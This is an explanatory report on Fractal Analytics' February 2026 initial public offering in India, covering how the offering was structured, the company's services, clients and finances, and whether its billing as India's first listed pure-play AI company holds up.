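# Fractal Analytics' 2026 share offering and its billing as India's first listed pure-play AI company

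## What happened in February 2026, and how does an Indian share offering work?

Fractal Analytics, a Mumbai company, sells AI and data-analysis services to large enterprises. In February 2026 it held its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. According to its allotment notice published on 13 February (Fractal Analytics, 2026), investors bought 31,523,948 shares, a little over 18% of the company, at ₹900 each. With a small discount for staff, the sale came to ₹2,833.9 crore, or about $314 million (a crore is ten million). Large institutions placed the first orders on 6 February, everyone else bid from 9 to 11 February, and trading began on 16 February on India's two main exchanges, the National Stock Exchange (NSE) and BSE.

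Part of the offering, ₹1,023.5 crore, was a fresh issue, in which the company sells new shares and receives the proceeds. The larger part, ₹1,810.4 crore, was an offer for sale, in which existing shareholders sell their shares and keep the money. Four shareholders sold, including a vehicle of the American investment firm TPG.

The press had called the offering a national first since November 2025. Republic World made the claim in its headline, *India's Fractal Analytics gets SEBI nod for country's first AI-focused IPO* (2025), and Outlook Money's *Fractal Analytics IPO Gets Sebi Nod* used the narrower term "pure-play", meaning that the company works only in AI. But the company later cut the offering's planned size by about 42%, as Entrepreneur India reported in *Fractal Analytics Scales Down IPO; Sets Price Band at INR 857–900* (2026), and the shares opened below ₹900 on the NSE on their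 first morning of trading.

Large sums in this report are in crore, an Indian unit equal to 10 million, and ₹1 crore was worth about $110,000 at the time. India's fiscal year (FY) ends on 31 March and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends, so FY25 ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Fractal sold shares in February 2026, the eleventh month of FY26, so investors' latest full-year accounts were for FY25. They also had half-year figures to September 2025.

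Fractal is much older than the current interest in AI. Its founders incorporated it in Mumbai on 28 March 2000 as Fractal Communications. It became Fractal Technologies a year later and Fractal Analytics in May 2004. Two of the seven people who signed the founding papers, Srikanth Velamakanni and Pranay Agrawal, have stayed with the company ever since. Both are graduates of the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad. Velamakanni is now group chief executive and Agrawal is a director. In 2013 the firm became a private limited company, which may not offer shares to the public. It changed back in May 2024, a necessary first step towards an IPO.

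### From the draft to the price band

An Indian offering begins with a draft prospectus, which the company writes with its investment banks and sends to the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the markets regulator. Fractal hired Kotak Mahindra Capital, Morgan Stanley, Axis Capital and Goldman Sachs, which filed the draft on 12 August 2025. Their covering papers, Kotak Mahindra Capital's *Fractal BRLM DD Certificate* (2025), include a 196-page checklist of how the company complies with each clause of SEBI's regulations. The filing fee was 0.1% of the planned size, which was then up to ₹4,900 crore of shares, so Fractal owed ₹4.9 crore before tax.

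SEBI then reviews the draft and sends back "observations". Its public list of offer documents records that it received Fractal's draft on 25 August, nearly two weeks after the date on the cover, and issued its observations on 18 November. Several other companies on the list received no observations because SEBI returned their drafts or they withdrew.

SEBI's observations let the sale proceed, but SEBI does not vouch for the accuracy of the prospectus or for the price. Newspapers described the observations as SEBI's approval, and Upstox's *Upcoming IPOs* (2025) explains that in SEBI's vocabulary they are equivalent to a go-ahead. Fractal Analytics' *Price Band Advertisement* (2026), however, carries the standard warning that they do not amount to approval of the offering or of the shares. The clearance lasts twelve months, of which Fractal used less than three. The two exchanges had agreed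 in principle on 14 October to list the shares.

On 2 February 2026 Fractal filed its updated prospectus with the Registrar of Companies, the office that keeps India's company records. It was a "red herring prospectus", the term for one that is complete except for the final price and whatever depends on it. Fractal Analytics' *Abridged Prospectus* (2026), the short version that goes out with the application form, leaves the numbers of shares blank. The company had fixed the sum it wanted to raise, so a lower price would have meant more new shares, about 12.0 million at ₹857 compared with 11.4 million at ₹900.

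Those two prices were the ends of the price band, the range within which investors may bid, which Fractal advertised on 3 February. Bidding is meant to settle the price within the band, but Fractal's band left little room for that. SEBI's rules require the top of a band to be at least 5% above the bottom, and Fractal's was 5.02% above. Bids below the ₹900 maximum also made up only 0.57% of the shares that investors asked for. The company and its banks therefore largely determined the price when they chose the band, before the public could bid.

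### Who could bid, and why institutions got three-quarters

Indian offerings divide the shares among classes of investor in advance. Fractal first set aside up to ₹60 crore of shares for its employees, at a discount of ₹85 a share. The percentages below refer to the remainder, called the "net offer".

| Category | Who belongs to it | Part of the net offer |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified institutional buyers | Mutual funds, insurers, foreign funds and similar bidders | At least 75% |
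| Non-institutional investors, larger | Other bidders applying for more than ₹1,000,000 of shares | Up to 10% |
| Non-institutional investors, smaller | Other bidders applying for more than ₹200,000 and up to ₹1,000,000 | Up to 5% |
| Retail investors | Individuals applying for up to ₹200,000 | Up to 10% |

Shares were sold in lots of 16, so the minimum application cost ₹14,400 at the top price. Angel One's *IPO Details* gives the maximum for retail investors as 13 lots, or 208 shares for ₹187,200. A fourteenth lot would have raised the total to ₹201,600 and moved the bidder into the next category.

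In an ordinary Indian IPO, institutions get at most half of the net offer and retail investors get at least 35%. Fractal could not use this route because, according to its abridged prospectus, it "did not fulfil requirements under Regulation 6(1)(b)" of SEBI's rules on share issues. That clause requires a company to have an average operating profit of at least ₹15 crore over the preceding three fiscal years and an operating profit in each of those years.

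The abridged prospectus gives the number of the clause but not the part that Fractal missed. Judging by the accounts, it was probably the second. In FY23 the company lost ₹31.5 crore at Fractal.ai, its main business, and ₹61.6 crore at Fractal Alpha, a small group of separately run ventures. The company as a whole lost ₹210.5 crore before one-off items and tax. It still reported a net profit of ₹194.4 crore that year, but only because of one-off items, which do not count towards operating profit. In FY24 the two segments together made ₹73.9 crore, but after costs outside the segments, the company lost ₹25 crore before one-off items and tax. Whether FY24 passes depends on which of those costs belong in operating profit. Fractal fails either way, because one year of operating loss is enough and it had one in FY23. Its FY25 profit of ₹211 crore before one-off items and tax could not make up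 for that.

A company that fails the test may still go public under Regulation 6(2), on stricter terms. It must let investors bid for the shares instead of naming a fixed price, and it must place at least 75% of the net offer with institutions. If it cannot, it must cancel the offering and refund every bidder in full. SEBI in effect lets professional investors judge companies without a steady record of profit. Fractal therefore could not have completed the sale without institutions, however many individuals wanted to buy. The rule also left only a small portion of the offering for retail investors, about 3.1 million shares.

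### From anchor day to listing

The first institutions to commit are the anchor investors, who receive their shares on the working day before public bidding opens, which for Fractal was Friday, 6 February. The company and its banks may give anchors up to 60% of the institutional portion, or 45% of the net offer under the 75% rule, and Fractal used the whole allowance. Other institutions get shares in proportion to their bids, but the company and its banks choose which anchors receive shares. A third of the anchor shares must still go to Indian mutual funds, and a further 6.67% to life insurers and pension funds, if they bid enough. Fractal's anchors paid ₹900, the top of the price band, so the public knew before bidding opened on Monday that large funds had accepted that price.

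Public bidding ran for three days, 9 to 11 February, from 10 am to 5 pm, with earlier deadlines on the last day for paper forms and large applications. When investors bid, their bank blocks the money in their own account until the company has decided who gets shares. Retail bidders could lower or cancel their bids until the close, while institutions and non-institutional investors could only raise theirs. This prevents large bidders from placing a big order on the first day to create an impression of demand and then withdrawing it on the third.

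Fractal allotted the shares on 12 February, after settling their division with the NSE, which supervised the process for both exchanges. The banks then took payment from successful bidders and released the rest of the blocked money. An intermediary that delays the release beyond two working days after bidding closes owes the bidder ₹100 a day or interest at 15% a year, whichever is higher. The shares were due in buyers' accounts on 13 February, and trading began on Monday, 16 February, the third working day after bidding closed.

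Retail buyers could sell on that day, but anchor investors had to keep half of their shares for 30 days and the other half for 90, until 14 March and 13 May 2026 according to Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics IPO*. Most shareholders from before the offering had to wait six months, until August, though SEBI exempts shares that employees received under stock plans.

The longest wait applies to a company's "promoters", the Indian legal term for the people who founded or control it. They must normally hold at least 20% of the company after an IPO and keep that stake for eighteen months. Fractal's promoters, Velamakanni, Agrawal and three others, owned only 18% when the company filed its draft, and the new shares were going to dilute that further. Kotak Mahindra Capital told SEBI that GLM Family Trust, a large outside shareholder, had agreed to make up the shortfall by locking up some of its own shares.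 The trust was also one of the four sellers in the offering. It sold ₹450 crore of stock in February 2026, while another part of its holding was locked up until August 2027.

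## What does Fractal sell, and how does it make money?

Fractal builds systems that help large companies make recurring decisions. It supplied predictive models to its first client, an Indian financial institution that wanted to approve loans within 30 minutes. Its clients today are larger and mostly abroad. Fractal calls the systems it sells them "enterprise AI", meaning AI built into the daily operations of a big organisation.

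### One engagement, from problem to running system

A case in Fractal's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) illustrates the company's work. The client, an unnamed industrial manufacturer, moves finished goods from its plants to its own distribution centres and then to customers around the world. Its planners booked goods to go by sea, but they often learned too late that a product was unavailable or a shipment was not ready. To stay on schedule, they switched the goods to air freight shortly before departure. The company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on air freight.

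Fractal built the remedy in two stages, starting with a machine-learning model, a program that learns patterns from past records. About a week ahead, the model flags the sea shipments most likely to be sent by air instead, which gives planners time to act. Fractal then added an optimisation program that recommends other ways to fill those orders.

Fractal says the system, once running, saved the manufacturer several hundred thousand dollars a month. Fractal's fee depended on the results. The savings figure is based on an estimate of how many shipments would otherwise have gone by air, and Fractal does not explain how it made that estimate.

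The company describes its method as "decision-backwards". Its staff first identify the decision the client needs to improve, then work out what data and algorithms are needed. In the freight case, the decision was what to do about a doubtful shipment a week before it was due to leave.

The annual report also describes projects that have little to do with forecasting. Sales representatives at a pharmaceutical company needed three to four days to answer doctors' questions, because each answer had to go through the medical and compliance teams. Fractal built a system that searches approved medical documents and returns an answer in seconds, with citations and a confidence score. So far, the client uses it for a few of its brands. For a consumer goods company, Fractal automated much of the work of building data pipelines, the programs that collect and prepare data for analysis, and says that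 engineers now build them about four times as fast. A large American health insurer hired Fractal to train software developers to work on AI projects. "Enterprise AI" includes a good deal of data engineering and staff training as well as AI models.

### What Cogentiq does

Fractal's main product is Cogentiq, a platform on which companies build and run AI agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Cogentiq includes ready-made agents, tools for them, connectors to the client's data, and controls for security and auditing. People can also build some applications on it with little programming.

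Fractal also sells finished applications on the platform. Cogentiq Invoice to Cash automates billing and collection so a company's customers pay sooner. Cogentiq CX answers some call-centre customers directly and helps staff with the others. Cogentiq Underwriting assesses risks for insurers and lenders.

Fractal's own teams also use standard components from Cogentiq when they build systems for clients, which saves them from writing the same software for every project. The platform can therefore bring in licence fees and reduce labour costs on service contracts, but the accounts do not show the size of either benefit. In its report for the year to March 2026, Fractal described clients as still moving from trials of Cogentiq to full use, so the platform's contribution before the share offering was probably modest.

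### How clients pay

A new client usually signs a master agreement that sets the general terms. Each project then gets its own "statement of work", with a scope, a timetable, a price and performance criteria. A client may have many of these running at once under different pricing terms. Fractal announced one contract with an existing American healthcare client that was worth more than $17 million over several years.

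The draft prospectus lists four pricing models in its management discussion, which the financial website India Infoline reproduces:

| Type of contract | What the client pays for |
|---|---|
| Time and material | Fractal's staff, at hourly, daily or monthly rates |
| Fixed price | A defined piece of work, or a continuing service, at a price agreed in advance |
| Output-based | An agreed output, often in stages as Fractal reaches milestones |
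| Subscription or licence | The use of an AI product |

These models divide the risk differently. If a project overruns, the client pays for the extra hours under a time-and-material contract, while Fractal bears that cost under a fixed-price contract. Fractal also keeps the gain if its staff finish a fixed-price project early. Output-based pricing is similar, but Fractal also risks earning nothing for work that misses the agreed result. Of the four models, only subscriptions allow revenue to grow without a matching amount of new work.

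Investors would therefore want to know how much revenue comes from each type, but Fractal does not publish the split. Its management discussion divides revenue by segment, industry and region, and the revenue note in its latest annual accounts divides it only by industry and segment. The company appears to track the split, however. Fractal's *Resolution of Audit Committee dated February 2 2026 approving the KPIs* (2026) lists "Pricing Mix" among many business measures and notes that it distinguishes input-based from output-based pricing.

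Kamal's press report, *Fractal crosses Rs 2,700 Cr revenue in FY25, regains profitability*, used the draft prospectus to divide FY25 revenue into ₹2,701 crore from "analytical services" and ₹64 crore from subscriptions, which would make subscriptions 2.3% of revenue. The article may simply have relabelled Fractal's two segments, because the smaller one also brought in ₹64 crore that year. But the growth rates suggest otherwise, since Kamal has subscription income rising by 167%, while the segment's revenue rose by 76%. Even if the split is real, it may count some product licences as services.

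The balance sheet also suggests that subscriptions bring in little of Fractal's revenue. Companies that sell subscriptions usually collect the money in advance and record it as unearned revenue until they provide the service. At the end of FY25, Fractal had ₹110.8 crore of unearned revenue, about 4% of its sales for the year.

Perhaps three-tenths or more of Fractal's FY25 revenue came from fixed-price or output-based contracts. This is a rough inference from the accounts, as Fractal does not give a figure. The company recorded ₹796.9 crore of that year's revenue, or 29%, as "contract assets" before it could send an invoice. The term covers completed work for which the right to payment depends on something other than the passage of time, such as reaching a milestone. Work billed by the hour seldom falls into this category.

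### Two segments of very different size

Fractal reports two business segments. Fractal.ai, which includes the services and the Cogentiq products, had revenue of ₹2,703.7 crore in FY25, almost 98% of the company's total. The segment made a profit of ₹378.8 crore before depreciation, interest and tax, or 14% of its revenue.

Fractal either founded or bought the AI businesses in Fractal Alpha. One, Asper.ai, makes software that helps consumer goods companies forecast demand and manage prices. Another, Analytics Vidhya, runs courses in data science and AI. In FY25 Alpha had revenue of ₹64.4 crore and lost ₹28.3 crore, less than half of its FY23 loss. In the six months to September 2025 its revenue rose 64% from a year earlier and its loss narrowed to ₹6.6 crore.

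Alpha is growing much faster than Fractal.ai and is closer to a software business, since its companies offer subscriptions and licences. But Fractal.ai's FY25 revenue was more than forty times Alpha's, so Fractal's results depend almost entirely on the Fractal.ai segment.

### A few very large clients

Fractal targets big companies. Its "Must Win Clients" are companies with more than $10 billion of revenue, a market value above $20 billion or more than 30 million customers. Fractal worked for 113 of them in FY25 and, according to ICICI Direct (2026), 122 in September 2025. Must Win Clients provided 80.8% of Fractal.ai's revenue in FY25, according to Outlook Business' *Fractal Files for ₹4,900 Crore IPO*.

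The reason for the rule is that a very large company has many departments and countries where Fractal can repeat a successful project. Five clients paid it more than $20 million each in FY25, up from one client two years earlier. Another 48 paid between $1 million and $20 million.

Fractal.ai's ten largest clients supplied 53.8% of its revenue in FY25, an average of about ₹145 crore each, and its twenty largest supplied 69.6%. Fractal names four of the top ten, which are Philips, Mars, Mondelez and C3 AI, an American seller of AI software. The other six did not consent to being named. Fractal has worked for its ten largest clients for more than eight years on average, which suggests that they are reluctant to switch suppliers.

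Still, Fractal lost a major client in 2009, when General Motors' bankruptcy cost it almost a tenth of its revenue, according to A Junior VC (2025), a publication about Indian start-ups. The firm survived by building models that helped American car lenders recover bad debts. In FY25 its largest client provided a similar share, 9.8% of Fractal.ai's revenue, or about ₹265 crore. That is more than the whole company's profit before one-off items and tax that year, which was ₹211 crore, although Fractal would also save some costs if the client left. The client's share had fallen to 8.2% in the half-year to September 2025, according to Equentis' *Fractal Analytics Ltd IPO*. The combined share of the ten largest clients rose slightly over the same period, to 54.2%.

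Most of Fractal's revenue comes from outside India. Clients in the Americas, chiefly the United States, provided 66.5% of Fractal.ai's revenue in FY25, and clients in Europe provided 17.7%. India accounted for about 8% of the whole company's revenue, according to Kamal's figures. Fractal earns mainly in foreign currencies, and a larger share of its costs than of its revenue is in rupees, so a weaker rupee tends to raise its profit.

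| Clients' industry | Share of Fractal.ai revenue, FY25 | Share in the half-year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods and retail | 39.3% | 37.5% |
| Technology, media and telecoms | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 13.8% | 17.0% |
| Banking, financial services and insurance | 11.0% | 12.2% |
| Others, mainly energy, travel and industrial companies | 6.0% | 6.1% |

Healthcare revenue has changed most. In the six months to September 2025, it was 49% higher than a year earlier, while revenue from consumer goods and retail rose 12%.

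Net revenue retention is a useful figure for a company with so few large clients. It compares what Fractal's existing clients at the start of a period paid during that period with what they paid in the one before. Fractal.ai's figure was 121.3% in FY25, meaning these clients increased their spending by about a fifth. It fell to 114.0% in the six months to September 2025, from 119.1% in the same months of 2024, which are a fairer comparison than the full year.

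The measure may also be somewhat inflated. In FY24 it was 110.2%, which would mean that existing clients alone increased Fractal.ai's revenue by 10.2%. Yet the segment's total revenue, including new clients, grew by only 9.8%. The most likely explanation is that the calculation omits clients who left. Fractal's definition accounts for clients who spend less but does not mention those who stop spending.

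### What the staff cost, and what they bring in

Fractal spent ₹2,004.8 crore on its employees in FY25, or 72.5% of revenue. Share awards to staff cost another 2.9%. The total includes salespeople and office staff as well as those who work for clients, so only part of it is the cost of delivering projects. Cloud computing and communications together cost ₹42.3 crore, about 1.5% of revenue. That is very little for an AI company, and it probably means that clients pay for most of the computing their systems need.

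Dividing the main figures by the number of employees at the end of each year shows where the recent improvement in profit came from:

| | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 4,221 | 4,639 | 5,254 |
| Revenue per employee | ₹4.7 million | ₹4.7 million | ₹5.3 million |
| Staff cost per employee, without share awards | ₹3.8 million | ₹3.7 million | ₹3.8 million |
| Staff cost as a share of revenue | 81.0% | 79.1% | 72.5% |

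Revenue per employee rose by 12% in two years, to roughly $60,000, while the cost per employee hardly changed. Fractal attributes this to raising its prices, keeping more of its staff busy on paid work, changing the mix of skills and locations on its projects, and looking for cheaper sources of talent. These are the usual methods of a consulting or outsourcing firm. A software company more often improves its margin by selling the same program to more customers.

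The gain did not continue into the following half-year. Fractal's workforce grew by 20.3% between September 2024 and September 2025, to 5,722 people, while revenue for the six months grew by 19.9%. Staff numbers were again growing about as fast as sales, as one would expect if most of the company's revenue depends on people's time.

Such a business needs little capital, and Fractal spent only ₹82.8 crore on equipment, software and similar assets in FY25. But its profit is sensitive to pay. A 5% rise in staff costs that Fractal could not pass on to clients would have cost it about ₹100 crore that year, almost half of its profit before one-off items and tax. To grow, Fractal must either find and train more people or earn more from each of them, through Cogentiq or through contracts like the freight one, where the fee depends on the result rather than the hours worked. Better AI could help it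 earn more per person, or it could reduce demand for such work.

### Profit, and what the adjusted figure leaves out

In the accounts Fractal Analytics gave investors before the offering, revenue grew fast but profit was much less regular. Amounts in the table are in ₹ crore.

| | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 | Half-year to September 2024 | Half-year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,985.4 | 2,196.3 | 2,765.4 | 1,300.7 | 1,559.0 |
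| Net profit or loss | 194.4 | −54.7 | 220.6 | 72.9 | 70.9 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 134.3 | 232.1 | 482.1 | 206.2 | 233.2 |
| Adjusted EBITDA as a share of revenue | 6.8% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| Cash from operations | −30.6 | 159.5 | 397.0 | 7.9 | −21.4 |

The one-off items behind the FY23 net profit came mainly from Qure.ai, which makes software for reading medical scans. Qure.ai was a Fractal subsidiary until 1 April 2022, when Fractal no longer counted as controlling it. Under accounting rules, a company that loses control of a subsidiary removes it from the group accounts and revalues its remaining stake at a fair market price. Fractal booked a ₹541 crore gain on this change, although the revaluation itself brought in no cash.

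After Fractal wrote ₹17.1 crore off other assets, its one-off gains came to ₹523.9 crore. These turned the year's underlying loss of ₹210.5 crore into a pre-tax profit of ₹313.4 crore. Net profit was ₹194.4 crore after ₹119 crore of tax. Most of that tax was a provision for what might eventually fall due on the Qure.ai stake. The ordinary business used ₹30.6 crore of cash in the same year. FY24 was the better year, despite its reported loss of ₹54.7 crore.

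Qure.ai also affected the FY25 result, but less. A further revaluation of the stake accounted for the year's one-off gains, which came to ₹27 crore after write-offs. India had also lowered its tax on long-term capital gains, so Fractal could cancel ₹37 crore of the tax it had set aside. Without these two items, net profit would have been about ₹160 crore instead of ₹220.6 crore. That was still a recovery from the losses of the previous two years, and the ₹397 crore of cash from operations is further evidence of it.

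Fractal prefers to present its performance as adjusted EBITDA. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation are yearly charges for wear on equipment and the ageing of assets such as software. Fractal's EBITDA was ₹398 crore in FY25. The adjusted figure excludes income from investments and currency gains, one-off items and Fractal's share of Qure.ai's losses. Excluding these makes sense for judging the main business.

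The other adjustments are harder to accept. Fractal also adds back the cost of employee share awards, cash bonuses linked to those awards, and retention bonuses for the staff of companies it has bought. These came to ₹132.2 crore in FY25, over a quarter of the adjusted EBITDA of ₹482.1 crore. Share awards dilute the other shareholders, though they use no cash. All three items are also part of employee compensation, which is Fractal's main expense. In FY23 the three items came to ₹250.7 crore, and subtracting them turns that year's adjusted EBITDA of ₹134.3 crore into a loss of ₹116.4 crore.

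In the latest half-year, adjusted EBITDA fell from 15.9% of revenue to 15.0%. But ordinary EBITDA rose from 10.1% to 11.9%, partly because Fractal spent less on the staff awards and bonuses that the adjusted figure excludes. Net profit was nearly flat because tax, interest, depreciation and amortisation together almost doubled, from ₹58.1 crore to ₹114.7 crore.

The negative cash flow in those six months is less worrying than it looks, because Fractal also generated little cash in the first half of FY25 (₹7.9 crore) before generating ₹389.1 crore in the second.

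## Is Fractal India's first listed pure-play AI company?

A "pure-play" share lets investors bet on one field and little else. Whether Fractal was India's first listed pure-play AI company depends on how broadly AI is defined. If it includes data analytics in general, another Indian company listed more than four years earlier. Under a narrower definition, Fractal has published no figures showing that AI makes up most of its business.

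### Where the phrase came from

In *Basis for Offer Price* (2026), the part of the prospectus that justifies the share price, Fractal calls itself "India's leading pure-play enterprise AI company", citing the consultancy Everest Group. Further on, it uses a longer description, a leading pure-play "data, analytics, and AI company". This is closer to the wording in the competitor comparison of Everest Group's *Everest Report* (2026), which also includes data and analytics, the two fields missing from the shorter description.

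Neither phrase means that Fractal was the first to list. That claim came from the press, including Reuters, and from firms that worked on the sale. White & Case, the law firm that advised the banks, called Fractal "the country's first pure-play AI firm to be publicly listed". Kotak Neo, which belongs to the same financial group as one of those banks, published an article for small investors titled *India's First AI IPO*. Fractal's own law firm, Latham & Watkins, was more careful, describing its client simply as a global enterprise AI company in *Latham Advises Fractal Analytics on US$314 Million IPO* (2026).

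Everest was not a disinterested source, because Fractal commissioned its report and paid for it. Everest Group's *Custom Research Agreement*, a file of the contracts between the two companies, gives the fees before tax:

| Contract | What Fractal bought | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | An industry report for an earlier IPO plan | $135,000 |
| April 2024 | An update of that report | $72,000 |
| April 2025, amended in May | Further additions | ₹2,377,000 (about $28,000) |
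| July 2025 | The right to display Everest's rankings of Fractal | $27,000 |

That comes to about $262,000 over three years. Fractal dropped the 2022 IPO, partly because of market conditions, and had the report updated when it tried again. Its draft prospectus dates Everest's engagement to 6 May 2025, but that is when the two companies signed the last amendment.

Indian companies routinely pay for the market research in their prospectuses, and Fractal disclosed that it did. The contracts limit Everest's statements about competitors to facts supported by data. But Fractal could influence how Everest framed the industry. The 2024 work plan allowed one to two weeks for comments from Fractal's senior staff and the banks. Next to the heading for the "data, analytics, and AI" market, Everest wrote, "We can call it AI & Data market, if suitable to Fractal", though it ultimately kept the longer name.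 Everest's disclaimer describes the whole report as "research opinions or viewpoints", so "leading pure-play" is best read as a paid consultant's opinion.

### How much of the work is AI?

Fractal does not separate its AI revenue from its older analytics revenue. Its abridged prospectus describes everything in both of its segments as AI, so the label also covers building data pipelines and training software developers.

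Everest estimates that enterprises worldwide paid outside suppliers $143 billion for data, analytics and AI services in FY25. About $46 billion of this, or 32%, went on what Everest calls "core AI-led" services, such as advising on AI and building, running and monitoring models. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, accounted for $14 billion, about a tenth of the total. Much of the remaining work is collecting, storing and organising data.

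Fractal's AI share is probably higher than the market's, since it is a specialist. But it clearly sells more than core AI. Its draft prospectus put the market it could serve in FY25 at $85 billion, nearly twice Everest's figure for core AI worldwide, so at least $39 billion of that market must be something other than core AI.

One can reasonably count the data work as part of the AI work. The freight model described earlier could not flag doubtful shipments without clean, current shipping records, and Everest also stresses that companies must spend heavily on data management before AI is of much use. This is a fair argument for calling Fractal an AI company, but a weaker one for calling it the first to list, because any analytics firm that builds predictive models can make the same argument, including those that listed before Fractal.

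Fractal was working in AI before 2022, the year some accounts say it turned to AI from traditional analytics. It had already started Qure.ai, the medical-scan business. Everest Group (2021) named Fractal and a rival, Mu Sigma, as the leaders among 15 specialists in analytics and AI services. Fractal signed the March 2022 contract, for a report on the "AI & Analytics industry", eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

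Fractal's AI work could even be dated to 2000, because Everest counts predictive analytics and demand forecasting as "traditional AI", which would include Fractal's first loan-approval models. That definition would also include much of the work that banks and their suppliers called statistics at the time.

The change after 2022 was mainly a move into generative AI. Everest's assessments for 2021 and 2022 praised Fractal's data science, design and cloud engineering. Everest first singled out Cogentiq, the agent platform, and Kalaido.ai, an image generator, in 2024. Fractal was therefore doing AI work long before the boom, but as one part of an analytics business. It still does not disclose how large that part is.

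### Mostly services

The split between products and services is clearer. Most of Fractal's revenue comes from services, and subscriptions probably bring in only 2% to 3%.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the work, also shows the difference. In FY25 it was 45.3% at Fractal.ai and 69.9% at Fractal Alpha, whose companies license software. Fractal.ai owns a good deal of software, but Everest notes that its staff use much of it on client projects and that the company does not currently license it separately. Entrepreneur India's *Fractal IPO* (2026) repeats the "first pure-play" billing but also refers to a "service-centric revenue mix".

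A company that sells services can be a pure-play AI business if all the services are AI, but the label is harder to check. A licence for an AI program appears in the seller's accounts as a sale of AI, while fees for a team of engineers look the same whether the team spent the month training a model or repairing a database.

### Models, patents and research

Fractal's claim is stronger on building its own AI. In its prospectus, the company reports that it has developed four generative foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. According to Everest, none of the competitors it compared with Fractal has reported developing any.

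Everest describes several Fractal models. Kalaido.ai makes images from written prompts in various Indian languages. Vaidya handles medical text and images. Fathom-R1-14B is a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Fathom DeepResearch combines two 4-billion-parameter models, one to search the web for evidence and the other to write up the findings. HDFC Securities' *Fractal Analytics Ltd* adds that Fractal released DeepResearch openly in October 2025, so others could use and modify it.

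The published scores are good for models of this size. On problems from two American mathematics contests held in 2025, Fathom-R1-14B outscored OpenAI's o1-mini and the low-effort setting of o3-mini. It also beat a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with more than twice as many parameters. Fractal ran these comparisons itself, and the OpenAI models it chose were the small, cheap ones of their day. Fractal also relies on other companies' models. In a Fractal research paper, Pioneer, the company's agent system for data science and software development, got its best results when it ran on o3-mini.

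As of 19 January 2026, Fractal and its subsidiaries had 28 registered patents and 38 pending applications. These cover fewer separate inventions, because Everest counts a patent once for each country where Fractal registers it and counts later additions to an application separately. Six of the 28 registered patents belong to Asper.ai, the demand-forecasting business in Fractal Alpha.

Fractal spent ₹143.6 crore on research and development in FY25, or 5.2% of revenue, compared with ₹142.2 crore, or 6.5%, the year before. Its research spending rose by only 1% while revenue rose by 26%. It spent about fourteen times as much on employees as on research, though the two figures overlap because researchers are employees.

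All of this shows technical ability and sets Fractal apart from an ordinary outsourcing firm, but it doesn't show much about how the company earns its money. Fractal does not report any revenue from the four models, and anyone can download the Fathom models for free.

### The model planned for the IndiaAI Mission

At the time of the offering, Fractal was also preparing a much larger model. The government had chosen it for support under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of more than ₹10,300 crore that, among other things, helps companies and universities build AI models in India. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*, Velamakanni described a plan for models of up to 70 billion parameters, five times as many as Fathom-R1-14B has. Some of the models would specialise in medical reasoning.

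The project was late by the time of the offering. Kapoor reports in *Fractal Analytics IPO Priced Lower Amid GPU Woes* that Fractal was still waiting for the government to allocate the Nvidia H100 processors it needed to train the model. "We don't have the compute yet," Velamakanni said, and the launch moved to 15 August 2026. Kapoor puts the government's subsidy at ₹120 crore, a quarter of the project's cost. That would make the total about ₹480 crore, more than Fractal's research spending for FY23, FY24 and FY25 combined. This estimate is uncertain because Kapoor also says Fractal is bearing 60% of the costs, which leaves 15% unexplained, and the site that published the article warns that some of its content may be AI-generated.

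Fractal did launch a medical model that same February, at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics launches Vaidya 2.0* (2026) reports that it scored 50.1 on the hard version of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle health conversations. That score was higher than those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

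FutureCIO's *Fractal launches Vaidya 2.0, outperforming leading models on healthcare AI benchmarks* links the launch to the IndiaAI Mission and calls Vaidya 2.0 the first in a series. But Vaidya 2.0 is unlikely to be the promised 70-billion-parameter model, because Fractal had no government processors shortly before the launch. Fractal describes it as "post-trained", meaning its researchers further trained an existing model, which takes far less computing power than building one from the start. *From Proposals to Products*, by the think tank IMPRI, also leaves Fractal out of its table of the main models launched under the Mission by February 2026. The largest model in the table, from the start-up Sarvam AI, has about 105 billion parameters.

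Whether Fractal met the August date is unclear. The Mission released two Indian foundation models in early November (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026). Later that month the government launched the Chariot-1 models, which came from a different company (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Without a confirmed release of Fractal's model, there are no results to judge. For now the model is evidence only of what Fractal intends to do, as it was for investors in February.

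### Who listed earlier, and the claim of no peers

LatentView Analytics, a Chennai company founded in 2006, is the main reason to doubt that Fractal is the first. Like Fractal, it analyses data for large companies. Latent View Analytics' *Red Herring Prospectus* (2021) is dated 29 October 2021, and its shares began trading the following month.

Everest, the consultancy that supplied Fractal's title, divides Fractal's competitors into three groups and places LatentView among the "pure-play" providers of data, analytics and AI services. LatentView had been on the stock exchange since 2021. Kotak Neo also names LatentView as a pure-play rival, in the same article that carries the headline about India's first AI IPO.

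Capillary Technologies, which listed in November 2025, three months before Fractal, is a weaker candidate. It sells subscription software that shops and brands use to run their loyalty schemes. It is more of a product company than Fractal, and its software uses AI, but its field is customer loyalty. If using AI in a product were enough to make a company a pure-play AI business, much of the software industry would qualify.

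QOSHE's *Fractal IPO* (2025), a column first published by the Indian business site Inc42, seems to take the same view. It reports Capillary's debut but still describes a truly "AI-native" company as missing from India's stock market. The columnist also thought investors might not see Fractal as a pure-play "deeptech" offering, a term for companies built on original research.

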